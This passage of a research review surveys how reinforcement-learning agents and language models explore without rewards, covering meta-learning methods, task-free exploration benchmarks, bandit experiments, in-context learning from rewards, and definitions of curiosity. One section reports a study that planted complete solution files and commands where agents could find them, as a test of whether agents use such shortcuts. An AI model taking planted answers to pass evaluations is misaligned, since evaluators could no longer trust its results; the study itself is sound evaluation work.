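The method uses rewards only during training. On each practice task, the agent collects 25 trajectories without using rewards, takes the learning step, and collects another 25. The rewards from this second round determine how training changes the starting weights, the offset and the second network. The second network therefore learns to produce scores that lead to good behaviour after the step. At deployment, the agent acts, scores its own actions with this network and takes one learning step. This step changes the agent's weights, so the method is not in-context adaptation.

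In the simplest test, a point on a plane had to move to a goal on its right, but an unknown rotation of the controls could send it in any direction. The second network learned to give its highest scores to moves towards the goal. When the researchers replaced a reward based on distance with a penalty of 1 for every step until the point arrived, MAML did much worse, while NoRML learned much the same scores. They also simulated a running robot whose two hip controls were sometimes swapped. NoRML adapted reasonably well after a single trial, while MAML needed at least five, even though MAML had access to the rewards.

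This works because the goal never changes. If the point had to reach a different place on each task, the agent could not learn which place from a record of its movements. The results are better evidence of adaptation than of deliberate exploration. The agent's first-round moves were widely spread, but the training rule did not directly credit them for the information they produced, the same weakness Stadie and colleagues noticed in MAML. The researchers had also tuned the initial level of randomness.

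### Learning without rewards and reading them later

By contrast, behaviour foundation models learn without task rewards and receive them only when someone gives them a task. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a model describes each state s by a list of features φ(s) and practises on many made-up rewards of the form φ(s)·z, where z is a list of weights. If a robot's two features were its height and its forward speed, z = (0, 1) would reward running and z = (−1, 0) would reward crouching.

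At test time, the agent takes a set of states and their rewards and finds the weights that predict those rewards best:

z\* = the z that minimises Σ (rᵢ − φ(sᵢ)·z)²

The agent then behaves as it learned to behave for that z. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning because it requires no further training, but it does require rewards. The usual method starts from a large reward-labelled dataset, while in a newer one the agent collects the rewards itself. Neither method could estimate z with the tray covered.

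Grigsby and colleagues combine this approach with meta-reinforcement learning in a method called MetaBFM. The designer can adjust two dials at test time, α and β, each between 0 and 1. The policy maximises

(1 − α) · (value under z) + α · (value of a reward mixture)

and the mixture is (1 − β) times a curiosity bonus plus β times the task reward. The bonus pays for reaching states that are new within the current block, and for observations that the agent's model of its environment failed to predict.

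Setting both α and β to 0 gives zero-shot reinforcement learning, and setting both to 1 gives ordinary meta-reinforcement learning. With α = 1 and β = 0, the policy explores without observing task reward, because the network multiplies its task-reward inputs by zero. But, like DREAM, it learned to do so from a bonus.

In the exploration setting, the agent moved a simulated robot arm to new parts of a tabletop in each episode. In the reward-following setting, it largely repeated its first attempt, which may have been the right choice because it had trained on those tasks. When the researchers added hidden targets to reach, the agent succeeded at close to chance in both settings. It kept improving in the zero-shot setting, which used rewards to estimate z.

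Another experiment shows how much the training rewards matter. The researchers trained a simulated walker on 10,000 variations of its body and surroundings, always rewarding it for walking. They then rewarded it for walking backwards, crouching or walking in a crouch. Ordinary meta-reinforcement learning failed to follow the new rewards, while MetaBFM's zero-shot setting kept improving long after the two episodes in a training block. Training on one reward had taught the meta-reinforcement learning agent how to walk with different bodies, but not how to find out what else might earn a reward.

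### Why preferences are still reward

*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) calls its method "reward-free" because the model receives comparisons instead of numerical rewards. In one version, a label marks the better of two actions in a given state, and in the other, the better of two complete trajectories.

In the experiments, these labels came from a hidden reward function. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, whose usual form for two trajectories with total rewards G₁ and G₂ is

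P(the first is preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G₁ − G₂)))

When two trajectories have total rewards of 3 and 1, the label favours the first 88% of the time. The label therefore gives some information about reward, but less than the totals would.

A label comparing two single actions can give more information than the immediate reward, because it tends to favour the action with the higher optimal advantage, which accounts for all the reward an optimal agent could collect afterwards. In a dark room where the only reward is at a hidden goal, the agent receives no reward until it arrives, but a label comparing two steps can show which one leads towards the goal.

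The model also doesn't choose what to find out, because other policies collect the data it reads before acting. Dong and colleagues show that comparisons can replace numerical rewards as information about a task. With high-quality records of the dark room, their models matched a Decision-Pretrained Transformer that had full access to rewards. But they did not test whether an agent explores without feedback.

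| Method | Where reward enters during training | What the agent uses at test |
|---|---|---|
| NoRML | Task reward after the learning step | Its own movements, scored by a learned network |
| MetaBFM, exploring | Curiosity bonus | No task reward |
| MetaBFM, zero-shot | Made-up rewards | Task reward, to estimate z |
| MetaBFM, reward-following | Task reward | Task reward |
| Learning from preferences | A hidden reward generates comparisons | More comparisons |

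### A hundred steps without a chore

In all these experiments, somebody still had a task in mind. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put language models into text-based worlds without giving them a task. They used the household game ALFWorld, a science simulation called ScienceWorld, and TextCraft, in which players gather materials and work out how to combine them. Each model could take up to 100 steps or stop earlier.

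To measure exploration without a task score, the researchers defined Exploration Checkpoint Coverage. For each world, a program reads the game's internal state and lists M checkpoints, which are places to reach, objects to find and actions that work, such as opening a drawer. Then

coverage = (checkpoints the agent found) / M

An agent that finds 10 of a room's 40 checkpoints scores 25% for coverage. The program checks the game's text for evidence of each discovery, so no person or model has to judge how curious the agent was. Coverage, like a count of squares visited, can overstate how much a randomly wandering agent explores, and the comparison includes no such agent.

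The researchers also measured whether the exploration was useful. Each model wrote a summary of what it had found. Qwen3-4B, the small language model used in the LaMer experiments, then attempted tasks in the same world with and without that summary. The table shows averages over the three worlds.

| Explorer | Coverage (%) | Change in later task success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2 | −0.7 |
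| Qwen2.5-7B after task-only training | 12.6 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after task-only training | 18.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5 | +8.6 |

Stopping early explains only part of the difference between models. In ScienceWorld, Llama and Claude Opus 4.5 both used nearly all their steps, but Llama found 34% of the checkpoints and Claude found 89%. Llama evidently spent most of its steps on actions that earned no new checkpoints.

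Task-only training, which is reinforcement learning that rewards a model only for completing set tasks, reduced coverage for both Qwen models. In one ALFWorld bedroom, a model trained this way read the opening description, which mentioned a bed, a table and several drawers, and immediately answered "done". Its summary contained general facts about household games and a remark that it needed to explore. Another model, whose training also rewarded exploration, spent 49 steps in the same room and found 87% of the checkpoints. It discovered, for example, that it could carry only one object at a time and had to pick something up before examining it.

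On average, summaries from all the open models made later success slightly less likely than no exploration did, perhaps because they filled the prompt with incomplete or irrelevant observations. Among these weak explorers, coverage doesn't predict usefulness well. Qwen3-4B found less after task-only training, yet its summaries did less harm. Differences of a point or two may be noise, since the researchers give no margins of error for this comparison. The larger gain from Claude's summaries is more convincing, though Claude may also have been better at writing summaries.

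### What training to explore added

Ye and colleagues then trained the Qwen models to explore. They alternated between rewarding success on tasks and rewarding coverage during exploration without a task. For each situation, the algorithm collected eight attempts and made those that scored above the group's average more likely. They usually ran five task attempts for every exploratory one.

The table shows how often Qwen3-4B completed its tasks, averaged over the three worlds. Here the same trained model both explored and did the tasks.

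| Training | Straight to the task (%) | After exploring first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 21.2 |
| Tasks only | 73.9 | 73.5 |
| Exploration only | 48.7 | 52.1 |
| Both | 77.2 | 79.5 |

Compared with task-only training, mixed training added 3.3 points even when the model went straight to the task. Exploring first added another 2.3 points. The first gain is more surprising because the model had no separate time to explore. In failed attempts, the task-only model repeated actions 63% of the time and never recovered from an error, whereas the model with mixed training repeated actions 25% of the time and recovered from 20% of errors. The model with mixed training had apparently learned to try something else when an action failed, which may explain the first gain.

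Coverage is an exploration bonus, again given only during training. Task training without it had made both models explore less. This fits the conditions described earlier, because a discovery was rewarded only if it helped finish the current task.

Telling an agent to explore is not an adequate substitute for training it to explore. *Learning to Explore* (Hua, Yue and Ren, 2026) tested this on AndroidWorld, where agents operate a phone. Models of three sizes, each trained by four methods, were told to try alternative actions in unfamiliar situations. The instruction lowered success rates in 8 of the 12 cases. Success rates fell by 3.3 to 4.9 points for all three models trained with LaMer, even though LaMer gives credit across attempts.

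The proposed remedy is another training reward, this one for useful exploration. It compares the estimated usefulness of the agent's current memory with that of its memory after adding a newly observed state. The second estimate is discounted by γ², because the agent needs one step to look and another to use what it saw. With γ = 0.9, the observation has to make the memory about 1.23 times as useful to outweigh the delay. This reward favours opening a drawer only when its contents are likely to help, whereas training on coverage alone rewards the agent for opening every drawer.

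### The instruction did part of the work

Ye and colleagues gave the models in their experiment no chore, but they did instruct them to explore. The prompt described the model as a curious agent whose goal was to understand its environment fully through systematic exploration. It also told the model to try different actions, note which ones it could undo, and trust what it observed over what it expected.

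Claude's 89.5% is therefore evidence that the model can explore thoroughly when asked, but not of how much it would explore without being asked. The fall after task-only training is also ambiguous, because a model that answers "done" may have lost some of its ability to explore or merely become less responsive to requests that contain no task. Running the same models with and without the exploration instructions would help separate these explanations.

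Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave his models more freedom. He told them in the prompt that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. He ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, a model wrote a note that it read at the start of the next one. It could also store memories and send messages to a human operator, who answered only when the model wrote first.

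The models' behavior followed three patterns rather than being random. In seven runs, including every run with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, they set themselves projects. One o3 run began with ant colonies, invented a search algorithm based on "negative pheromones", and wrote a program to test it, though the model had no way to run the program. In four runs, the models experimented on themselves. In the other seven, including all three with Claude Opus 4.1, they mostly wrote philosophy about their own nature.

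One of the self-experiments, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, came close to exploration in the strict sense. The model predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its stored notes instead. It then recorded that the prediction had failed and planned a new test with broader categories of action. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) proposes that a language-model agent is curious only if it keeps a model of what it is investigating, improves that model through interaction and uses it to choose actions. For open-ended curiosity, the agent must also decide for itself what to predict. The Gemini run has some of these features, at least in what the model wrote. The paper argues that current agents do not explore curiously, because they vary their actions by sampling from a fixed distribution.

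Szeider's experiment has two limitations as evidence of exploration without a task. First, the prompt described the model as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. Second, the model had little to explore. Apart from testing its own tools and behaviour, it could learn something new only by asking the operator, and the number of messages ranged from 0.7 per run for o3 to 8.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.

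Szeider set all the models to choose their words with little or no randomness, so some consistency between runs is to be expected. He thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design. A model trained heavily on completing projects might well begin one when it has nothing else to do. Testing whether it explores would require putting it in an environment with unknown objects and rules, without using the word "exploration".

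### Finding something without using it

An agent can also come across valuable information and ignore it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by putting complete solutions where agents could easily see them. They used three tests in which agents have a task but receive no reward while they work. In two, which involve programming and computer administration, the researchers put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In the third, AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, the researchers added a command whose description said it returned the complete solution.

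They counted a discovery when the solution's name or description appeared in something the agent read, and an interaction when the agent opened, ran or otherwise referred to the solution in a command. The table gives the range across three models.

| Test | Runs with a discovery (%) | Runs with an interaction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 78.6–81.2 | 37.1–50.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53.4–98.2 | 5.9–17.4 |
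| AppWorld | over 90 | at most 6.3 |

Opening the file takes a step or two and could make all the remaining work unnecessary, so the value of information is very high. Yet the agents usually ignored it. In AppWorld, the description appeared in 97.5% of gpt-oss-120b's runs, but the model used the command in only 0.5%.

Some of this may be restraint, because a model might treat opening a file of answers as cheating. Other results suggest that inattention is also a cause. When gpt-oss-120b had more room to reason on Terminal-Bench, the share of discoveries it followed up rose from 18% to 46%. Adding a file-editing tool reduced that share in every comparison on SWE-Bench. Engländer and colleagues suggest that an agent with a dedicated editor starts editing out of habit before it has examined its surroundings.

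Narrow training also improved a model's first attempt but made its later attempts less varied. The researchers trained one copy of a model on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of computer tasks, then tested both on AppWorld with the solution command available. The AppWorld specialist completed 44.2% of tasks on a single attempt, compared with 34.5% for the other copy, but it used the solution command in 3.7% of attempts, compared with 6.3%. Over ten attempts, the specialist succeeded at least once on 65.8% of tasks, compared with 69.0% for the other copy.

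These agents might do well on a coverage test and still gain little from what they found. Ye and colleagues largely avoided this problem by putting a summary of the discoveries into the prompt before the task began. Engländer and colleagues' agents had to notice that something unexpected mattered and change their plans mid-task.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests both finding information and using it. Each environment is a small turn-based game in which the agent sees a grid of coloured squares and chooses from a few actions. The game has a goal, but the agent gets no instructions, so it has to play to work out the goal, the rules and what each action does.

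The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people, so a slower win earns less. Experiments use up actions and can therefore lower the score, just as the trial pull on the two-lever machine can reduce the reward.

People can solve all the environments. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score among leading AI models when the test was released in March 2026, at 0.50%, according to an April revision of the foundation's paper. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, the foundation reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its Standard harness.

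A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. It passes on what happens and controls how much of its earlier moves the model can still read. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. OpenAI announced that its model "saturates" the test. The foundation uses the 62.7% score for comparison with other models. The Next Web (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the two scores come from different harnesses and do not show progress over time.

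The same model scored 37 points higher with different software around it, which suggests that keeping track of earlier discoveries matters a great deal for exploration, as memory did for Rentschler and Roberts's agents. The total score doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra chose better experiments with the second harness or only made better use of what it found.

The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is strong evidence that models have become better at playing games with unexplained rules. An agent that ignored the results of its actions could hardly score so well. But a high score doesn't require much exploration. An agent that has seen many similar games can guess the rules after one or two moves. It uses fewer actions than an agent that tests the rules carefully, so it will score higher. Training that improves such guesses would raise the score while reducing exploration.

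The agents' early moves would be better evidence than their totals. Researchers could give an agent the same unfamiliar level twice, clearing its memory in between. They would tell it the first time that many more levels with the same rules will follow, and the second time that none will. If the agent explores for the sake of later levels, it should test more of the rules the first time.

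## Whether language models explore and learn in context

A language model often does better at a task when its context, the text it can read, includes a record of earlier attempts. People describe this as learning from reward or as exploration, but both descriptions claim more than that the model's behaviour improves as its context fills. Learning from reward means that the rewards in the record cause the improvement. Exploration, the strongest claim, means that the model chooses some of its actions in order to learn.

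Suppose a model reads that somebody pulled the right-hand lever of the two-lever machine and won a coin, and the model then pulls the same lever. It is copying if it would have done so even had the record shown no coin, and using reward if it did so because of the coin. Even if it used reward, it hasn't explored, because somebody else chose the informative pull.

A rising score is enough to show that a model improves. To show that reward matters, an experimenter has to change the rewards in the record and keep everything else the same. To show that the model explores, the experimenter has to examine which actions it chooses when it knows little.

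### The first slot-machine experiments

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, without training them to explore. In the main game, one of five buttons paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%, and the model had 100 rounds. The prompt explained the game and gave the results so far.

The researchers wrote 32 versions of the prompt by combining five two-way choices. They described the options as buttons or as advertisements, and either hinted that the model should balance exploration and exploitation or said nothing about it. They gave the history as a raw list or as totals and averages for each option. The model had to name one option or give a probability for each, and it either reasoned first or answered directly.

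Rewards over 100 rounds were too noisy to separate good players from bad, so the researchers looked for runs in which the player never chose the best button in the last 50 rounds. They call this a suffix failure.

| Player | Runs with a suffix failure (%) | Median reward (0 = worse buttons only, 1 = best only) |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1 | 0.47 |
| Greedy | 48 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, plainest prompt | 50 | 0.63 |
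| GPT-4 with hint, averages and reasoning | 30 | 0.68 |
| The same, with a second reminder to reason | 0 | 0.47 |

The last row is the only combination of model and prompt that the researchers count as a success. Its reward is lower than the plainest prompt's because a model that settles early does very well when it happens to settle on the best button. That luck matters less over time. In a 500-round game, GPT-4 with the plainest prompt chose the best button only a few times in more than 60% of runs, and its reward fell well below Thompson sampling's.

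Two of the other prompts asked for probabilities. With these, GPT-4 avoided suffix failures, but only because it kept choosing all five buttons about equally often, so it hardly used the information it collected.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran each GPT-4 prompt in the table only ten times, so the second reminder's effect is a difference of three runs and could be chance. They tested the successful prompt again with 200 rounds and 40 runs, and GPT-4 had suffix failures in 3% of runs. When they replaced the averages with the raw list, it had them in 12%. GPT-4 could therefore explore quite well when they told it to explore and gave it the averages. They used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so these results are weak evidence about what current models can do.

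### Greedy models that know better

A greedy model does use reward, since it picks whichever option has rewarded it best so far. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. Given ten buttons and 50 choices, the smallest model tried 40% of the buttons on average and the two larger ones 65% when they wrote out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. The models tried hardly any new buttons after the tenth choice.

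The smallest model also tended to copy its context. When the researchers filled the context with repeated presses of one button, it chose that button up to 96% of the time, even if the button earned little reward. The largest model did so only 14% of the time and mostly chose the button with the best record. So the two models failed for different reasons, and only the larger one was responding to reward.

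Schmied and colleagues then asked the largest model to follow UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard version of the optimistic method described earlier. The model had to calculate each button's score and press the button with the highest. It identified the right button in 87% of its written calculations. But after a correct calculation, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. The researchers call this a knowing-doing gap.

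Trying few buttons can be reasonable. With 20 buttons and 50 pulls, the larger models tried only 45% of the buttons and still lost less reward than UCB, which uses its first 20 pulls to try each button once. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short game, but a short game is also a good reason to explore less, because there are fewer pulls left to use what the model learns. The knowing-doing result is better evidence of a fault, because the model had been told which rule to follow and didn't follow it.

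Training the smaller models with reinforcement learning helped. The researchers used a pool of 512 machines and gave each pull credit for the rewards that came after it. The 2-billion-weight model's coverage of the buttons fell at first, then rose to about 12 percentage points above where it started, as one would expect if exploring reduced its reward until it learned to use the results. Adding a bonus of 1 for each untried button during training raised coverage from 50% to 70%. The untrained 27-billion-weight model came close to UCB when the researchers had it try every button once at the start, so it could use information that it would not have collected by itself.

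### Newer models and noisier tasks

More recent experiments still find too little exploration, though their explanations differ. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports on two-lever games in which either both levers gave a reward 25% of the time, or one did so 75% of the time and the other 25%. The models learned slowly from results and chose almost deterministically. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, changed how the choices looked but not the underlying strategy. Some of the added variety consisted of answers in the wrong format.

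Models that reason at length often say they are exploring. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) compares such statements with what the models did. Reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning. Another model scored each piece of reasoning for how strongly it expressed an intention to explore. These scores had no measurable correlation with how rare the chosen option was or how much it differed from earlier ones, and only a weak correlation with how much new ground it covered.

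The paper attributes this to the models being unable to tell which options are unexplored, even though they act on their intention to explore. A tool that estimated uncertainty made all three correlations positive. Because of this inability, a model's claim to be exploring is poor evidence that it is. Gemma 2 had a different fault, since it worked out the right button and then pressed another.

*Explore or Confirm?* (2026) tests five newer models on a task with noisy measurements, where an agent must divide its effort between measuring new options and checking promising ones. The prompt doesn't mention measurement error or suggest repeating any measurements. The results for three of the models are below.

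| Model | Value of final pick | Exploration loss | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.70 | 1.04 | 0.02 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7.67 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.69 | 0.70 | 0.38 |

Each row adds up to about 8.76, presumably the value of the best option available. Exploration loss would then be what a model lost by never measuring the best option, and selection loss what it lost by picking the wrong one of those it had measured. Gemini 3.1 Pro found better options than Gemini 2.5 Flash but was worse at recognising them, a difference that can't be seen from their almost equal final scores. All three models lost more to exploration than to selection, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and Sol used no reasoning on at least half of its turns.

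### What happens when the rewards are wrong

On a slot machine, a model can improve only by using the payouts, because nothing else distinguishes the buttons. In programming, a model can also learn from the attempts themselves. Song and colleagues (2025) claim in their paper's title that language models are "in-context reinforcement learners". In this kind of method, the model reads its raw attempts and their rewards, then tries again. *TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Song and colleagues' results cover scientific experiments, creative writing and olympiad-level mathematics.

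Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, reproduced the improvement but questioned its cause. They tested Qwen-3.5-9B on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and on tasks in the ScienceWorld simulation. For the programming problems, the reward was the fraction of tests that the program passed. The model made 50 attempts at each programming problem and 10 at each ScienceWorld task. After each attempt, they added the attempt and its reward to the model's context.

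They compared four ways of recording the reward:

- the true reward
- a flipped reward, so that a program that passed 90% of its tests appeared to have passed 10%
- a random reward
- no reward

All four produced nearly the same improvement over a model that saw no earlier attempts. Flipped rewards did slightly worse than true ones on the programming problems, but much better than no context. Final scores were 2.8 percentage points higher with true rewards than with random ones on MBPP+ and 0.5 points higher on HumanEval+, but 0.8 points lower in ScienceWorld. None of these differences was statistically significant.

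The experiment could have missed a modest effect. With 40 tasks in each set, the 95% interval for the advantage of true rewards over no rewards on HumanEval+ runs from −5.6 to +13.0 percentage points. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the effect is zero.

In a second experiment, six models received the same five attempts at each problem, and only the rewards changed. In 213 of the 360 task-model pairs, seeing the attempts with their true rewards gave no improvement. In another 133, it helped, but random or flipped rewards did at least as well. True rewards beat both in the remaining 14 pairs (3.9%).

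The count of 14 is weak evidence that the reward didn't matter, because ties were probably common and the researchers counted every tie as support for that conclusion. If scores never tied and rewards made no difference, true rewards would still beat both alternatives by chance in at least a third of the 147 pairs that improved, which is 49. Ties may have been common because many of these problems were too easy or too hard for any label to change the score.

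### Copying earlier attempts

Kwon and colleagues also measured how often the model repeated earlier attempts. They had Qwen-3.5-9B write 500 programs under each condition and counted how many had the same structure as one of ten earlier attempts. The share was 16.3% when the model could not see those attempts and 34.3% when it could read them without their rewards.

| What the model could read | Repeats of any attempt (%) | Repeats of the worst (%) | Repeats of the best (%) |
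|---|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 16.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Attempts without rewards | 34.3 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Attempts with true rewards | 30.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Attempts with every reward set to 0 | about 27 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| True rewards and an instruction to try something different | about 30 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| True rewards, with brief reasoning first | about 28 | 1.3 | 5.7 |
| A written summary of what went wrong | about 12 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

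True rewards had an effect in the right direction, making the model repeat the best attempt more often and the worst less often, and flipping an attempt's reward reversed this. But seeing a failed attempt, even with its low reward attached, still made the model more likely to produce it. Moving the best attempt to the end of the record had a much larger effect than the rewards did, raising its repeat rate from 3.0% to about 13%.

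To compare these influences, the researchers measured how much more probable an attempt became when it was in the context. For the worst attempt, the average log-probability per token rose by 0.416, so each token became about 1.5 times as likely on average. Attaching a reward changed this increase by at most 0.058, or 14%. The difference between true and flipped rewards was larger, at 0.114, or 27% of the increase.

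The results with brief reasoning deserve more attention than the paper gives them. When the model wrote a short thought before its program, it repeated the best attempt more than four times as often as the worst. The reasoning may have helped the model either use the rewards or see which program was correct. Repeating the test without the rewards would show which explanation is right.

The model's gain from the record depended little on whether the record made sense. On MBPP+, it scored 0.245 with its own earlier attempts, 0.243 when the researchers shuffled the lines of those attempts, and 0.251 when they spliced attempts together, which usually produced code that would not run. Attempts at a different problem lowered the score to 0.122. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the record must concern the right task, but their ScienceWorld results support this less well. There, the model scored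 about the same with records from another task (−43.0) as with its own history (−42.2), and only random actions lowered the score much, to −68.2.

These results suggest that seeing many failed attempts will not push a model to try something new. The failed attempts mainly led it to copy them, even when the prompt told it to do something different. A summary of what went wrong did not lead to copying, which may be why LaMer did better with written reflections alone than with reflections and full records together.

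The findings come from models of 4 to 9 billion weights and mid-sized commercial models, tested mostly on programming and with raw records. In ScienceWorld, the model also had to name its next action without explanation. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numerical rewards in ScienceWorld with words such as "failure" and "partial success", the model did clearly worse with flipped labels than with true ones. They did not test creative writing or olympiad mathematics, so Song and colleagues' claim about reward could still hold for those tasks.

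TR-ICRL shows that a model can improve in context without a true reward. For each question, the method retrieves similar questions without their answers and has the model answer each one eight times. It treats the most common answer as correct, tells the model whether each answer matched it, and has the model write feedback. With this material in context, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 7.9 to 18.8. The most common answer is often right, so rewards based on it carry some information. However, the method also takes a vote on the final answer, which may account for part of the gain.

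### The argument that sampling is not curiosity

Even a model that used every reward perfectly might never choose an action to learn from it. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues reach their verdict on current language-model agents as follows:

1. While a language model is in use, its weights are fixed. It is a function that turns a context into probabilities for the next token.
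2. Raising the temperature, searching over several answers or retrieving documents changes the context or how the system samples from those probabilities. It doesn't change the function.
3. In reinforcement learning, curiosity has meant learning to predict the environment and acting in order to improve those predictions.
4. Current agents don't do this, so they explore stochastically, not curiously.

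The paper turns the third step into four commitments and adds a fifth for agents that choose their own subject. It also proposes a behavioural test for each of the first four.

| Commitment | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| Predict the environment | The agent predicts an action's outcome before acting, and the experimenter scores the prediction. |
| Update from interaction | After a set of observations, the agent predicts new outcomes better than an agent that didn't see them. |
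| Act to learn | Among actions of similar value to the task, the agent prefers the more informative one, and stops doing so when its internal reward for learning is removed. |
| Retain the improvement | Predictions stay accurate after the context is cleared, but not if the agent's lasting memory is cleared too. |
| Choose what to investigate | None proposed |

Most of the systems they criticise fail for one of three reasons. Some reward a model for varied output, which measures the model and not its surroundings. The same criticism could apply to *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which uses "in-context exploration" to mean trying several ideas within one piece of reasoning. Its training method penalises short reasoning after a wrong answer. Other systems store notes or useful code but never use predictions to decide what to try next. Still others, such as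 AlphaEvolve, search impressively for answers, but people set the questions, so these systems lack the fifth commitment.

These judgements apply to systems whose design anyone can inspect. When the relevant computation may be hidden inside a network, the authors say only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity.

"Stochastic" is an odd description of the models in the slot-machine experiments. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran their plainest prompt at temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness, and *Explore or Confirm?* used the same setting for all its models. The models did poorly because they settled on one option too soon. "Stochastic" here means that the model draws its actions from a fixed function, so the argument depends on whether a fixed function can be enough.

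### Replies from Bayesian inference and meta-learning

One reply is that a fixed function can still predict better as its context grows. In-context learning can amount to implicit Bayesian inference, as in the trained networks described earlier.

Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this could satisfy the first two commitments. They object that predicting well doesn't make an agent choose actions that would improve its predictions, and that anything stored only in the context is lost when the context is cleared. They add that neither prompting nor different sampling can fix this. But they credit their own best example, a system called WorldLLM, with all four commitments even though its weights stay fixed, which suggests that the weights don't need to change. WorldLLM keeps written hypotheses about its environment, revises them after each result, and uses its prediction errors to choose actions.

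The authors argue that ordinary reinforcement learning changes weights between episodes, so it produces a better policy but not one that revises its predictions as it acts. They concede that meta-reinforcement learning complicates this argument, because the trained network runs its own learning procedure while it acts. Wang and colleagues' slot-machine agent, for example, had fixed weights, yet it gave up coins to pull the eleventh lever and then used what it learned. The authors don't say which commitments such a network would fail to meet.

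The disagreement is over the second half of the test for acting to learn. The first half is essentially the equal-payoff test, which an agent that had learned the value of information would pass. The second half requires removing the agent's internal reward for learning. An agent trained only on coins has no such reward to remove, so it can't pass, however carefully it investigates. The test is meant to exclude such agents, to separate curiosity from behaviour that task reward drives entirely.

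Their definition of curiosity is therefore narrower than this report's definition of exploration, which requires only that an action's outcome be part of the reason for choosing it. Exploration doesn't need the fourth commitment either. An agent playing ten pulls only has to remember those ten results, which its context can hold. An agent may explore without being curious in their sense, so their conclusion does not settle whether language models explore.

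### Training a policy to learn

If in-context learning can supply the predictions, a designer could train a separate policy to seek out observations that improve them. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) work out when this is possible. The ideal reward is information gain, the amount by which an observation is expected to reduce uncertainty about how the environment works. On the two-lever machine, the first pull of the right lever has an information gain of 0.88 bits, and every later pull has none.

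Surprise is easier to measure, because it requires only the network's prediction:

surprise = −log₂ ρ(observation | history)

Here ρ is the probability that the network gave to what happened. Average surprise equals information gain plus unavoidable noise. If a third lever were known to give a reward at random half the time, each pull would produce 1 bit of surprise and no information gain, so an agent that sought surprise would pull it forever.

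The authors' alternative asks whether an observation helps to predict later ones:

r = Σ [ log ρ(later observation | full history) − log ρ(later observation | history without this one) ]

If the agent pulls the right lever twice, the first result makes the second predictable, and the reward averages 0.88 bits. If it pulls the right lever once and only the left lever afterwards, the first result gets no credit because nothing later depends on it. If play is long and varied enough, the reward approaches the true information gain.

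This works for slot machines and for experiments in which one trial doesn't affect the next. In a maze, however, an observation can help to predict the next one without teaching the agent anything about the maze. If wind blows the agent to a random square, seeing where it landed makes its next position easier to predict, even if it already knows the map. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that in environments where chance and earlier states both affect what happens next, no reward calculated from a finite number of the network's predictions always equals information gain.

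They tested the idea on three problems with independent trials: estimating an unknown function, guessing the code in the game Mastermind, and discovering how potions change stones. For each, they trained a small transformer to predict the results of random actions, then froze it and used its predictions to reward a separate policy.

When results were free of noise, policies trained to seek surprise did well in Mastermind and the potion game. With noise, they did worse than random choice on all three problems. In the function problem, for instance, they tended to measure where the noise was greatest. Policies trained on the new reward still did well despite the noise, and in the function problem they did as well as policies trained directly on the final test of knowledge.

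As with DREAM, the exploration came from a bonus given during training. The experiments did not involve language models, and the authors expect difficulties extending the method to them because large models' predictions are often badly calibrated. A predictor trained on random actions may also become less accurate on the more informative data that a good explorer collects.

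## Whether such exploration is independent of earlier objectives

Nearly every agent described so far had some training before it explored anything. If a network tries the right lever because such pulls raised its total reward during training, its exploration depends on an old objective, even though it now receives no reward for exploring. How far this is true depends on which of at least four senses of "independence" is meant.

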